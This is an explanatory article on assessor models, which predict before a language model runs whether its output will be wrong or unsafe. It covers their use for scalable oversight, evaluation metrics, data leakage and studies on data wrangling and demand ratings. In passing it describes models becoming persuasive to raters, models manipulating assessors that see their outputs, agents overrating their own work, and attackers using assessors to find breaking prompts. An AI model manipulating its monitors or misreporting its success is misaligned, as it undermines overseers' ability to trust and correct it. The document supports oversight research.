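# Assessor models for the scalable oversight of language models: predicting unsafe outputs and feeding back corrections

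## What an assessor model is and why it might help oversight

An assessor model is a machine-learning model that predicts how well another AI system will do on a particular input. It learns from past results of that system, and often of other systems too, and usually makes its prediction before the system produces any output. Most published assessors predict ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer to an exam question. Researchers have also proposed assessors for unsafe outputs and suggested that their predictions could help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

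Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two particular medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot is the subject system and the question is the task instance. Before the question reaches the chatbot, a copy goes to the assessor, along with a description of the chatbot. The assessor estimates the probability that this chatbot will give an acceptable answer to this question, say 0.35. It bases the estimate on patterns in earlier results, for instance that this chatbot has often gone wrong on questions naming two drugs and a dose, and does not answer the question itself. Whoever runs the chatbot then decides whether to let the question through, refuse it, or pass it to a pharmacist.

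### Definition and origin

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed introduced the concept in *Training on the Test Set* (2022), a short paper in a conference track for forward-looking ideas. Their complaint was about averages. An evaluation typically ends in one aggregate figure, such as 80% of a benchmark correct, and that figure leaves open how the system will behave on the next new problem. They proposed to treat the individual test results as training data for a second model, a conditional probability estimator written as

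R̂(r | π, μ)

Here π is a profile of the AI system, μ describes the particular problem it faces, and r is the score it gets. The hat marks an estimate, and the vertical bar means "given". In the example above, R̂(r = 1 | π, μ) = 0.35. The title plays on a well-known mistake in machine learning, training a system on the questions later used to test it. An assessor avoids this mistake because it trains on another system's test results, but it must itself be tested on cases it has not trained on.

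An assessor is trained on evaluation records, which are triples of the form ⟨π, μ, r⟩. In *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022), the first study of assessors for language models, π can include a system's architecture, settings and deployment conditions. The score r can be any measurable outcome. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a longer statement of the research programme, calls this outcome a validity indicator and gives correctness and safety as the clearest examples.

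The same work uses six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%, to show why averages are not enough. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's depends on fog. For two of the six, no simple function of road and fog predicts performance well. A buyer who compared averages would see no difference between the systems, but an operator could make the first one much safer by keeping it off winding roads. The example also shows a limit of assessors, which can only anticipate failures that follow some pattern in the features available to them. Finding that pattern is sometimes as hard as the original task. For example, if a classifier gives every case the same label, predicting where it fails requires learning to classify the cases.

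Hernández-Orallo and colleagues went on to propose that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. The definition doesn't require the system's developer to build it. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) note that external auditors could, since the assessor needs only the input and the system's characteristics. Each system doesn't need an assessor built from scratch, either. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes assessors for a single system and assessors that generalise across several, using models that range from a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) to a fine-tuned language model.

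### Predicting before or after the output

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes anticipative from reactive prediction. An anticipative predictor runs before the system does and estimates p̂(V | i, s, u), the distribution of the validity V given the instance i, the system s and the user u. A reactive predictor runs after the system has produced an output o but before anyone uses it, and estimates p̂(V | i, o, s, u), which is also conditioned on that output.

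Seeing the output o should help an assessor, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that deciding after the fact is easier, especially for safety. A threat is easier to spot in a finished text than to predict from the request. However, the operator has to spend compute on every output, including those it discards, and some systems, such as self-driving cars, produce actions that can't be discarded after they are assessed.

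*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores language models and assessors in pairs, forbids assessors from using the subject model's outputs. The rule is meant to avoid wasted computation and to prevent the subject from manipulating the assessor. The paper draws a parallel with training on human approval, which has made language models more persuasive to the people judging them. A persuasive answer cannot sway an assessor that never receives it. Assessors may still use the subject's internal activations on the prompt, so some permitted assessors require running part of the subject model.

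### Neighbouring tools

Many AI systems already provide their own confidence estimates. A language model assigns a probability to each word it generates, and a user can also ask it how likely it is to succeed. These estimates usually require running the system, and they usually cover only success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a language model can give well-calibrated probabilities for the next word without estimating how toxic its text will be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* adds that a system that must both do a task and predict its own success has two optimisation goals that can conflict.

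Recent evidence suggests that models are poor at assessing their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 hard software tasks, then had agents built on the same model estimate the chance that each patch was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *IntroLM* (2026), in which a language model learns to estimate from the prompt alone whether its own output will be good, is a borderline case of an assessor. It makes its prediction before the output exists, but the prediction comes from inside the model being assessed, so an auditor without access to that model could not produce it.

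Filters are the most common safety layer in deployed products. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a prompt filter screens the main model's input and a response filter screens its output. The response filter is a reactive predictor. The prompt filter is closer to an assessor, but the two differ in π. A filter that takes only the request as input gives the same verdict whichever model will answer, whereas an assessor can rate the same request as safe for one model and risky for another. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* counts moderation filters among trained predictors of validity, and its example of content moderation uses the safety scores of a model's past responses to similar prompts, which effectively makes it an assessor.

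A reward model takes a prompt x and a finished response y and returns a number r = R(x, y), which is higher for responses that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model provides the learning signal for the language model being trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula uses only the difference between two rewards, adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. A reward of 2.3 by itself therefore doesn't show how likely a response is to be acceptable, which is what an assessor estimates.

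Language-model judges also work on finished outputs. A judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade a response or pick the better of two. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where the reference labels are human preferences, a judge that agrees with people about 85% of the time scores only about 0.48 on Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, κ ranged from 0.27 for the weakest judge to 0.88 for the strongest. Judges matter to assessors because they can supply the score r in each evaluation record. An assessor trained on those scores learns to predict the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

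### Scalable oversight

To supervise an AI system, people have to be able to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Scalable oversight is the problem of continuing to do this as the systems improve. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as giving reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, to systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. For example, they ask whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or looking anything up. The model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of outdated research and uninformed chatter.

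*LLM Wardens* (2026) mentions that oversight is limited by the volume of output as well as the difficulty of the tasks. A company's reviewers may be able to judge any single conversation but unable to read a million of them. Most proposed techniques use AI to help the human judge. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a person, and in other schemes a model critiques another model's work. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call the field amplified oversight because the AI amplifies what human overseers can do. An assessor gives more limited help, estimating where things are likely to go wrong without offering an argument or critique.

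### What an assessor could do for overseers

The most direct use of an assessor is to send risky inputs to people. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that, when an assessor predicts an unacceptable output, the operator could reject the input, redirect it to a more reliable system or have a human supervise it. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests a day and fails on 2% of them, and staff can check 100. Checking 100 at random would catch about two failures, while checking the 100 that an assessor rates as riskiest would catch 30 if 30% of those were failures. Staff who picked the requests themselves may not do much better than random, since Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people only marginally beat random guessing when they predict whether GPT-4 will succeed. This use mostly addresses the volume of requests, and it assumes that the human reviewer can judge the cases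 they receive.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also explicitly connect assessors to scalable oversight. They suggest that assessors could signal inputs where supervision may fail, or flag prompts "that induce convincing but invalid outputs", as can happen in RLHF when a rater rewards an answer that only looks right. This would be more useful than simple triage because it addresses cases where people lack the skill to judge, but it is also harder to build. If the scores in the evaluation records come from raters who were themselves convinced, the records will count convincing wrong answers as successes, and the assessor will learn to predict approval. It has to learn instead from more reliable scores, such as checked answers or expert verdicts. Ideally it would predict correctness and approval separately and flag prompts where approval is likely and correctness is not. Pacchiardi and colleagues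 make the suggestion in a brief discussion of safety, and their benchmark measures only how well assessors predict correct answers. Whether the idea could work where nobody can supply more reliable scores is a separate and harder question.

An assessor's prediction might also be used for correction. The subject, or the people who train it, would receive the prediction and change something in response. This extends what Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues mention a related use, in which assessors help set the difficulty of a training curriculum. But a probability alone is little help in making a correction, because a number such as 0.35 doesn't show what is wrong with the answer a chatbot is about to give. Later designs return more information. For example, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studies a predictor that takes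 an AI agent's proposed action and returns a yes-or-no judgment of risk, the rules the action would break and a written explanation.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that, in all of these uses, people may assume a system is safe because it has an assessor, when the assessor only makes it safer, and stop paying attention. Attackers could also use an assessor to search for prompts that break a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge that the benefits outweigh both risks, but they have no measurements to support this.

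### How to tell a good assessor from a bad one

Three measures recur throughout the literature. A small example with five prompts and three assessors shows how they differ. Each number is an assessor's predicted probability that the subject's answer will be acceptable, and the second column shows whether the answer was acceptable.

| Prompt | Acceptable? | Assessor A | Assessor B | Assessor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
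| 1 | yes (1) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes (1) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | no (0) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | yes (1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | no (0) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.162 | 0.281 | 0.240 |
| **Average prediction** | 0.60 observed | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an assessor ranks acceptable cases above unacceptable ones. It is the share of pairs, each made of one acceptable and one unacceptable case, in which the assessor gave the acceptable case the higher number. Here, three acceptable and two unacceptable cases make six pairs. Assessor A ranks every pair correctly except prompts 4 and 3, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half, so Assessor C, which gives every prompt the same number, scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

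The Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, and lower is better. For Assessor A the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.162. Even the best possible prediction can have an expected score above zero. If a subject answers a prompt acceptably on 70% of attempts, at random, the best prediction is 0.7, and its expected Brier score is 0.21.

Calibration means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases given a 0.8 should turn out acceptable. Five cases are too few for a proper check, but the averages illustrate the idea. Assessor B's numbers are exactly half of Assessor A's, so the two have the same ranking and the same AUROC, but B's average prediction is 29% when 60% of the answers were acceptable. Assessor C's average matches the overall rate exactly, but its predictions are useless for deciding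 which prompt to send to a person.

B's fault is much easier to repair than C's. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical rescaling of the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after the patch was finished cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Such rescaling only stretches or shifts the numbers, so it cannot improve a poor ranking.

The Brier score can be misleading when one outcome is rare. If one response in a hundred is harmful, an assessor that gives every prompt a 1% chance of harm gets a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent, but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues warn against comparing raw Brier scores across subjects with different success rates.

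AUROC can also be used to test the assumption that seeing the output makes prediction easier. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates both before and after the code was written. The earlier estimates ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewing agent and distracts it from how hard the task was. However, with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, and all six figures are not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The predictors were also the coding models themselves, with no training on past results.

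## Building an assessor from evaluation records

An assessor has past results to learn from, unlike the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. Building one takes five steps: collect evaluation records, describe each system and task instance as a set of features, split the records into training and test sets, train the assessor, and test it on the records it has not seen. Zhou and colleagues carried out all five in 2022 on language models that are long obsolete, but each step is simple enough to follow in detail.

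Zhou and colleagues wanted to find out whether a far smaller model could identify the prompts on which a language model was almost certain to fail, so that nobody would have to pay for those answers. At the time, the largest GPT-3 model cost about 6 cents per 750 words, whether the answer was right or wrong.

### Collecting the records

The study used data wrangling, which means putting messy spreadsheet entries into a consistent format. Suppose a column contains dates written in a dozen different ways. The user converts two by hand, and the language model has to convert the rest the same way. Researchers call the worked examples in a prompt "shots", so this is a 2-shot prompt. The dataset has 119 tasks of this kind in seven domains: dates, emails, free text, names, phone numbers, times and units.

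Zhou and colleagues took their records from the logs of two earlier evaluations. The first supplied about 146,000 results from four sizes of GPT-3, tested with 0 to 10 shots: Ada (350 million parameters), Babbage (1.3 billion), Curie (6.7 billion) and Davinci (175 billion). The second, a large collaborative benchmark called BIG-bench, supplied about 86,000 results from 22 Google models known as BIG-G, which had 2 million to 128 billion parameters and were tested with 0 to 3 shots. Each result scored 1 if the model's output matched the target string exactly and 0 otherwise.

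All the models ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word. At higher temperatures, a model can get a prompt right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so a single score would be a noisy measure of its chance of success.

Reusing old logs takes few resources, but an assessor can learn only from what they contain. The logs Zhou and colleagues used had about 36,500 records for each GPT-3 model and only about 3,900 for each BIG-G model. They also included the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its answers but no such probabilities for BIG-G, so Zhou and colleagues could compare the assessor with the subject's own confidence only for GPT-3.

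### Turning records into features

The assessor was a random forest, which takes table rows rather than free text as input, so each record had to become a row. The columns for the system, π, held an identifier for the model, its architecture, its number of parameters, and whether it was dense or sparse (a sparse model uses only part of its network for each word). The columns for the instance, μ, held the number of shots, an identifier for the prompt template, and the answers to 54 yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether it contains digits, contains an @ sign, or starts with a lower-case letter. Simple pattern-matching rules can answer all of these questions.

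The 54 questions apply separately to every string in the prompt. A 2-shot prompt has two example inputs, two example outputs and one new input, so it has 5 × 54 = 270 features. An n-shot prompt has (2n + 1) × 54 features, so a 10-shot prompt has 1,134. A complete record might consist of Curie's system features, the 270 answers for a particular 2-shot prompt, and a score of 1.

The only firm requirement is that every feature be available without running the subject. The features in this study met that requirement but were crude. The forest could detect that a string contained digits and punctuation, but not that 31/02/2021 is an invalid date. Later assessors, such as those in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use word embeddings or the full text of the prompt.

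### Splitting the data

Shuffling all 232,000 records and setting some aside as a test set would make the test score too high, because each instance appears in many records. A single awkward phone number could have up to 44 GPT-3 records (four models with 11 different numbers of shots) and up to 88 BIG-G records. After a shuffle, most of these would land in the training set and a few in the test set. The forest could then learn that almost every model failed on this phone number and use that to predict that Ada fails on it too. In real use, there are no earlier results for a new prompt.

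Zhou and colleagues avoided this kind of leakage by putting all of an instance's records, for every system and every number of shots, in either the training set or the test set. This gave about 194,000 training records and 38,000 test records.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the shuffled version would leak. It covers 6,727 runs by 17 AI agent models that had attempted the same tasks several times. A predictor that used only how often the same model had failed in its other attempts at a task reached an AUROC of 0.894 in predicting whether a run would fail. A predictor that read the run but not the history reached 0.726. Leaked records in the data-wrangling study would mostly have come from other models, so each would have been less informative, but there would have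 been many more of them.

An assessor can also take a shortcut when its records include the same model and task with different numbers of shots. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, predicted average scores on whole BIG-bench tasks from 56,143 records. They point out that a model's 2-shot score is easy to predict when its 1-shot and 3-shot scores are in the training data. With a random split, their best predictor explained more than 95% of the variance in scores. When they tested it on combinations of task and model family absent from its training data, the figure fell to 86%.

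How much a leak inflates results also depends on the learner, and random forests are among the more vulnerable. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports an experiment in which a fifth of the test rows were copied into the training data of eight small datasets. AUROC rose by 2.55 percentage points for random forests and by 0.65 for logistic regression, which has less capacity to memorise individual rows. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found the same pattern across about 2,000 datasets. Of the six algorithms Roth compared at 10% duplication, only nearest-neighbour methods and single decision trees were more affected than random forests. Neither study used evaluation records, and both copied rows exactly, labels included, so their figures don't show how large the effect would have been for Zhou and colleagues.

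Even the careful split leaves a weaker form of overlap, because problems from the same task can appear in both the training and test sets. If each problem appears once in every combination of GPT-3 model and number of shots, 146,000 records come from only about 3,300 distinct problems, or about 28 per task. A test problem that asks for the year in a date would usually have very similar problems in the training set.

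Overlap of this kind can greatly inflate a detector's measured performance. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to detect its wrong answers to questions about scientists. When they split the questions at random, so that questions about the same person fell on both sides, the classifier's AUROC was 0.904. When they kept each person on one side, it was 0.730 (a table in the paper gives 0.765). Some of the drop may come from another change to the test procedure. A detector that deleted keywords and measured how the model's preference changed lost less than 0.01, perhaps because its features were less useful for recognising a particular person.

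*GRADE* (2026) has a starker example, from 600 runs of a coding agent on only 35 tasks. Adding information about how the agent's steps depended on one another seemed to improve failure prediction by 0.085 in AUROC. When all runs of a task stayed on the same side of the split, the change was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The right split depends on what the assessor is for. The split that Zhou and colleagues used is reasonable for a company that processes the same kinds of spreadsheet every week, because its assessor will mostly meet new rows from familiar tasks. That split is too lenient for an assessor that has to handle new kinds of work. Pacchiardi and colleagues cover both situations by training assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and testing them on the rest of it and on a separate collection of difficult tasks.

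### Training and testing

The forest had 100 decision trees and a minimum node size of 5 records. Each time a tree divided the records, it could use only a random half of the features, which makes the trees differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues chose these settings by trying alternatives on 16% of the training data, without using the test set.

The baseline was the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own output. This is a demanding baseline because GPT-3 has already processed the prompt and produced an answer, while the assessor has only the table of features.

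| Subject | Average accuracy | AUROC, assessor | AUROC, own confidence | Brier score, assessor | Brier score, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.524 | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Babbage | 0.580 | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Curie | 0.625 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Davinci | 0.689 | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| All GPT-3 records | 0.604 | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

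The assessor performed nearly as well as GPT-3's own confidence but did not beat it for any of the four models. The gap in AUROC was under 0.01 for the two smallest models and 0.027 for Davinci. Davinci's confidence was the most informative of the four, while the assessor did no better on Davinci than on Curie. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but an assessor with fixed, crude features could well fall further behind as the models it assesses improve.

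About 55% of the GPT-3 test records were successes, so an assessor that always predicted 0.55 would have a Brier score of about 0.25. Against that, 0.135 is a large improvement. To find out why it was still worse than GPT-3's 0.110, Zhou and colleagues divided the score into two parts. Put all the cases with the same predicted probability pₖ into a group, let nₖ be the size of the group and N the total number of cases, and let qₖ be the share of the group that succeeded. Then

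Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/N) qₖ(1 − qₖ)

The first sum is the calibration loss, which is zero when predictions match observed frequencies. The second is the refinement loss, which is low when the assessor sorts cases into groups where nearly all cases succeed or nearly all fail. For example, if an assessor gives 100 prompts a 0.8 probability of success and 60 of them succeed, the calibration loss is 0.2² = 0.04 and the refinement loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

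The assessor's calibration loss was 0.024, against 0.005 for GPT-3, and its refinement loss was 0.111, against 0.105. About three quarters of the combined gap came from calibration, which is easier to fix than refinement. Zhou and colleagues suggest isotonic regression, a method that adjusts the probabilities to fit observed frequencies without reversing their order, but they didn't try it.

Results for the BIG-G models were weaker. AUROC was 0.894 for all the sparse models together and 0.884 for all the dense ones. These combined figures make the assessor look better than it is, because within each family they are higher than the AUROC for every individual model except the smallest, which almost never succeeded. The AUROC for the dense model with 128 billion parameters was 0.857.

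The difference comes from pooling. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues explain it with two coding tasks, one that an agent solved in nine of ten attempts and one that it solved in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but it cannot distinguish failures from successes within either task. Similarly, an assessor can raise its pooled score by predicting more failures for a 2-million-parameter model than for one with 8 billion, but this does not help an operator who runs only one model.

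The number of shots could explain part of the high GPT-3 figures, because GPT-3's accuracy varied greatly with it. In an earlier evaluation, Davinci's accuracy was 56% with one shot and almost 90% with ten. An assessor can therefore rank many pairs correctly just by counting the examples in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues don't report AUROC separately for each number of shots, so it isn't clear how well their assessor would do for a user who always supplies three examples. Differences between models can't explain the high figures, since the assessor also scored above 0.9 on each model separately.

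### Removing features

Zhou and colleagues also ran an ablation, retraining the assessor with different sets of features but always keeping the 54 text features. The AUROC was between 0.909 and 0.917 when the assessor had the model's identifier, its parameter count, or both. With neither, the AUROC fell to between 0.865 and 0.869, and the Brier score rose from about 0.13 to about 0.17.

The assessor can use either the model's identifier or its parameter count, because both indicate the model's size, and larger models were generally more accurate. The parameter count worked slightly better. It is also more useful for a new model, whose identifier gives the assessor no information, because the assessor can still compare the model's size with the sizes of models it has seen.

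The assessor reached an AUROC of about 0.87 without either feature, which shows that the same prompts tend to be hard for many models. Describing the system added only roughly 0.05. Much of that gain probably came from telling strong models from weak ones, because the test pooled 26 models of very different sizes. The gain could be much smaller for ranking the prompts sent to a single model.

Removing the number of shots made almost no difference, but the number may still have mattered. A prompt with more examples has more text features, so the forest could recover the number from the remaining columns, and an ablation measures only what a feature adds to the others. The model's architecture also added little. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the different families mostly solved the same instances, but say the assessor may have missed the differences.

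### Rejecting prompts at a 1% threshold

To test the assessor in practice, Zhou and colleagues rejected any GPT-3 prompt to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success. The totals in this table are sums of their four counts.

| | GPT-3 failed | GPT-3 succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Let through | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
| Total | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

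The paper's text gives 24,604 GPT-3 test instances, 221 fewer than the table's total, and doesn't explain the difference. This has little effect on the rates. The assessor's rejection rate is 21.5% with the table's total and 21.7% with the text's figure.

GPT-3 failed on 95.8% of the rejected prompts. The rule caught 46.0% of all failures and lost 1.6% of the correct answers (the paper reports about 1.5%), so it avoided almost 23 failures for each correct answer lost. This works well for someone who wants to save money, but is much less useful to someone who needs reliable output, because 6,004 failures still got through. The failure rate was 30.8% among accepted prompts, compared with 44.8% among all prompts. A higher threshold would catch more failures but lose more correct answers, and the right balance depends on how much each kind of mistake matters.

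The table also shows that the predictions were poorly calibrated for the rejected prompts. All had a predicted chance of success below 1%, yet 4.2% of them succeeded. The software that Zhou and colleagues used normally computes a forest's probability as the share of trees that predict an outcome. With 100 trees, a probability below 1% would then mean that no tree predicted success. But the trees were all trained on the same records, so they can easily make the same mistake.

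Zhou and colleagues estimate that the rule would save roughly the same share of compute as of prompts, about a fifth. This is probably too high. It would be right if rejections fell evenly across the four models, but Davinci has about 95% of their combined parameters and failed least often, so most of the rejected prompts may well have been meant for the smaller models. The assessor itself uses negligible compute. Each tree has about 20,000 nodes, so a prediction takes around 1,400 comparisons, while one pass through Davinci involves 175 billion parameters.

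### A narrow task and no safety labels

All these results come from one family of tasks with short, highly regular inputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their text features are specific to data wrangling and leave open whether assessors would work on other tasks. Features such as digits and @ signs are informative when the task is to extract the domain from an email address, but they would reveal little about a legal question or a request for medical advice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that later work extended assessors to more than 100 BIG-bench tasks, where the assessors predicted success better than the subjects' own confidence did.

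The subjects were also much weaker than current models. Even Davinci failed on almost a third of these prompts on average, which gave the assessor many examples of failure to learn from. The patterns it learned, such as which kinds of punctuation went with mistakes, may not apply to later models.

Above all, none of the 232,000 records has a safety label. The same procedure would work with safety labels, but the task would be harder. A computer can check whether two strings match, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether a response is harmful, and both make mistakes. Harmful responses may also be rare. Nearly half of the GPT-3 test records were failures, while a well-behaved chatbot may produce a harmful response only once in many thousands of conversations. Finally, a dangerous request can contain the same kinds of characters as a harmless one.

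## Describing task instances and subject systems

Features such as digits and @ signs suit spreadsheet entries, but an assessor for general requests needs features that remain meaningful across tasks. It also needs a description of the subject system, which is difficult to produce when a company discloses little about a new model beyond its name. The choice of description matters much more on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, where quite different descriptions lead to similar predictions.

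### What an assessor can read in a prompt

Surface patterns like those in the data-wrangling study are the features that take the least computation, but text embeddings carry more information. An embedding represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Older methods, such as GloVe and Word2vec, assign each word a fixed list, and an assessor can use the average over the words in a prompt. Averaging discards word order, so "Can I stop drug A before I start drug B?" and "Can I stop drug B before I start drug A?" have the same average.

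Newer embedding models process the whole text at once. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) compared several kinds of embedding on two collections of test questions. When the test questions resembled the training questions, embeddings from an OpenAI model most often gave the best predictions. Each of these embeddings consists of 3,072 numbers, but the first 1,024 were enough.

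Another option is to fine-tune a language model on evaluation records so that it takes the full text of the prompt and outputs a probability of success instead of the next word. This keeps all the information in the prompt, but training takes far more computation.

With all of these methods, the assessor has to learn from the records alone which properties of a text make it difficult. The alternative is for a person or another model to rate the difficulty first, in terms of the abilities and knowledge that the question calls for. (An assessor with access to the subject's internals can also read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt.)

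In 2024, Schellaert and colleagues extended assessors to more than 100 BIG-bench tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that their method also worked across model sizes. BIG-bench dates from 2022, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* is the most detailed attempt to rate questions by their demands. The numbers below come from the 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the paper in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*). The method gives every question a level on each of 18 scales.

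| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences |
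| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality; volume |

Levels run from 0, meaning that the question doesn't require the ability, to 5+. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question of level l, so one in 100 for level 3 and one in 10,000 for level 5. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using the same rule on every scale is meant to make a 4 in logic comparable with a 4 in chemistry.

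One medical question in the study, about a 58-year-old man, has level 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for social cognition. A false-belief puzzle in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has moved might have level 4 for social cognition and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Atypicality and volume cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is high when a question is unlikely to have appeared in textbooks, tests or websites, so a model cannot simply have memorised the answer. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. An exercise with ten easy additions, marked correct only if all are right, is harder than one with a single addition but needs no more mathematical skill.

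A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the question wrong by guessing. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options and close to 100 for a good open-ended question.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. For each rating, the researchers gave it the question and a rubric that describes every level with three examples, and told it to reason step by step before choosing a level. The prompts did not include the subject's answer, so the ratings can be used as features for predictions made before the subject runs.

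To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. The paper measures agreement with an index that equals 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human consensus averaged 0.86, and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. Values above 0.7 usually count as good, but the index is lenient. By its standard formula, two raters who always differed by one level on a six-level scale would score about 0.83. The ratings are therefore better evidence that a question is fairly hard than that it belongs at level 4 and not level 3.

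Rating prompts in daily use also takes a lot of computation. A benchmark's ratings can be reused for every model, but each new prompt needs its own. Eighteen ratings of up to 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) could take 18,000 tokens, while the study capped most subjects' answers at 2,000. The paper reports that six of the scales predict success about as well as all eighteen, which would reduce the number of tokens by two thirds. Even so, the method is better suited to occasional high-stakes questions, or to choosing between models, than to screening every message to a cheap chatbot.

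### Three assessors on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The study compared three assessors for each of 15 language models, ranging from Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84%. The assessors were a random forest that received only the 19 demand ratings, a random forest that received averaged GloVe embeddings, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. For each subject, training took about 4 seconds for the forest with demand ratings and 160 seconds for the forest with embeddings, both on a laptop processor, and 300 hours on a graphics processor for LLaMA.

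The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly in science, mathematics, law and reasoning about time. The researchers tested the assessors on new questions from tasks used in training, and on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives averages over the 15 subjects, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates after sorting the predictions into ten bins. An ECE of 0.04 means that the predictions are off by about 4 percentage points on average.

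| Test questions | Measure | Demand ratings | GloVe embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | ECE | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | ECE | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | ECE | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

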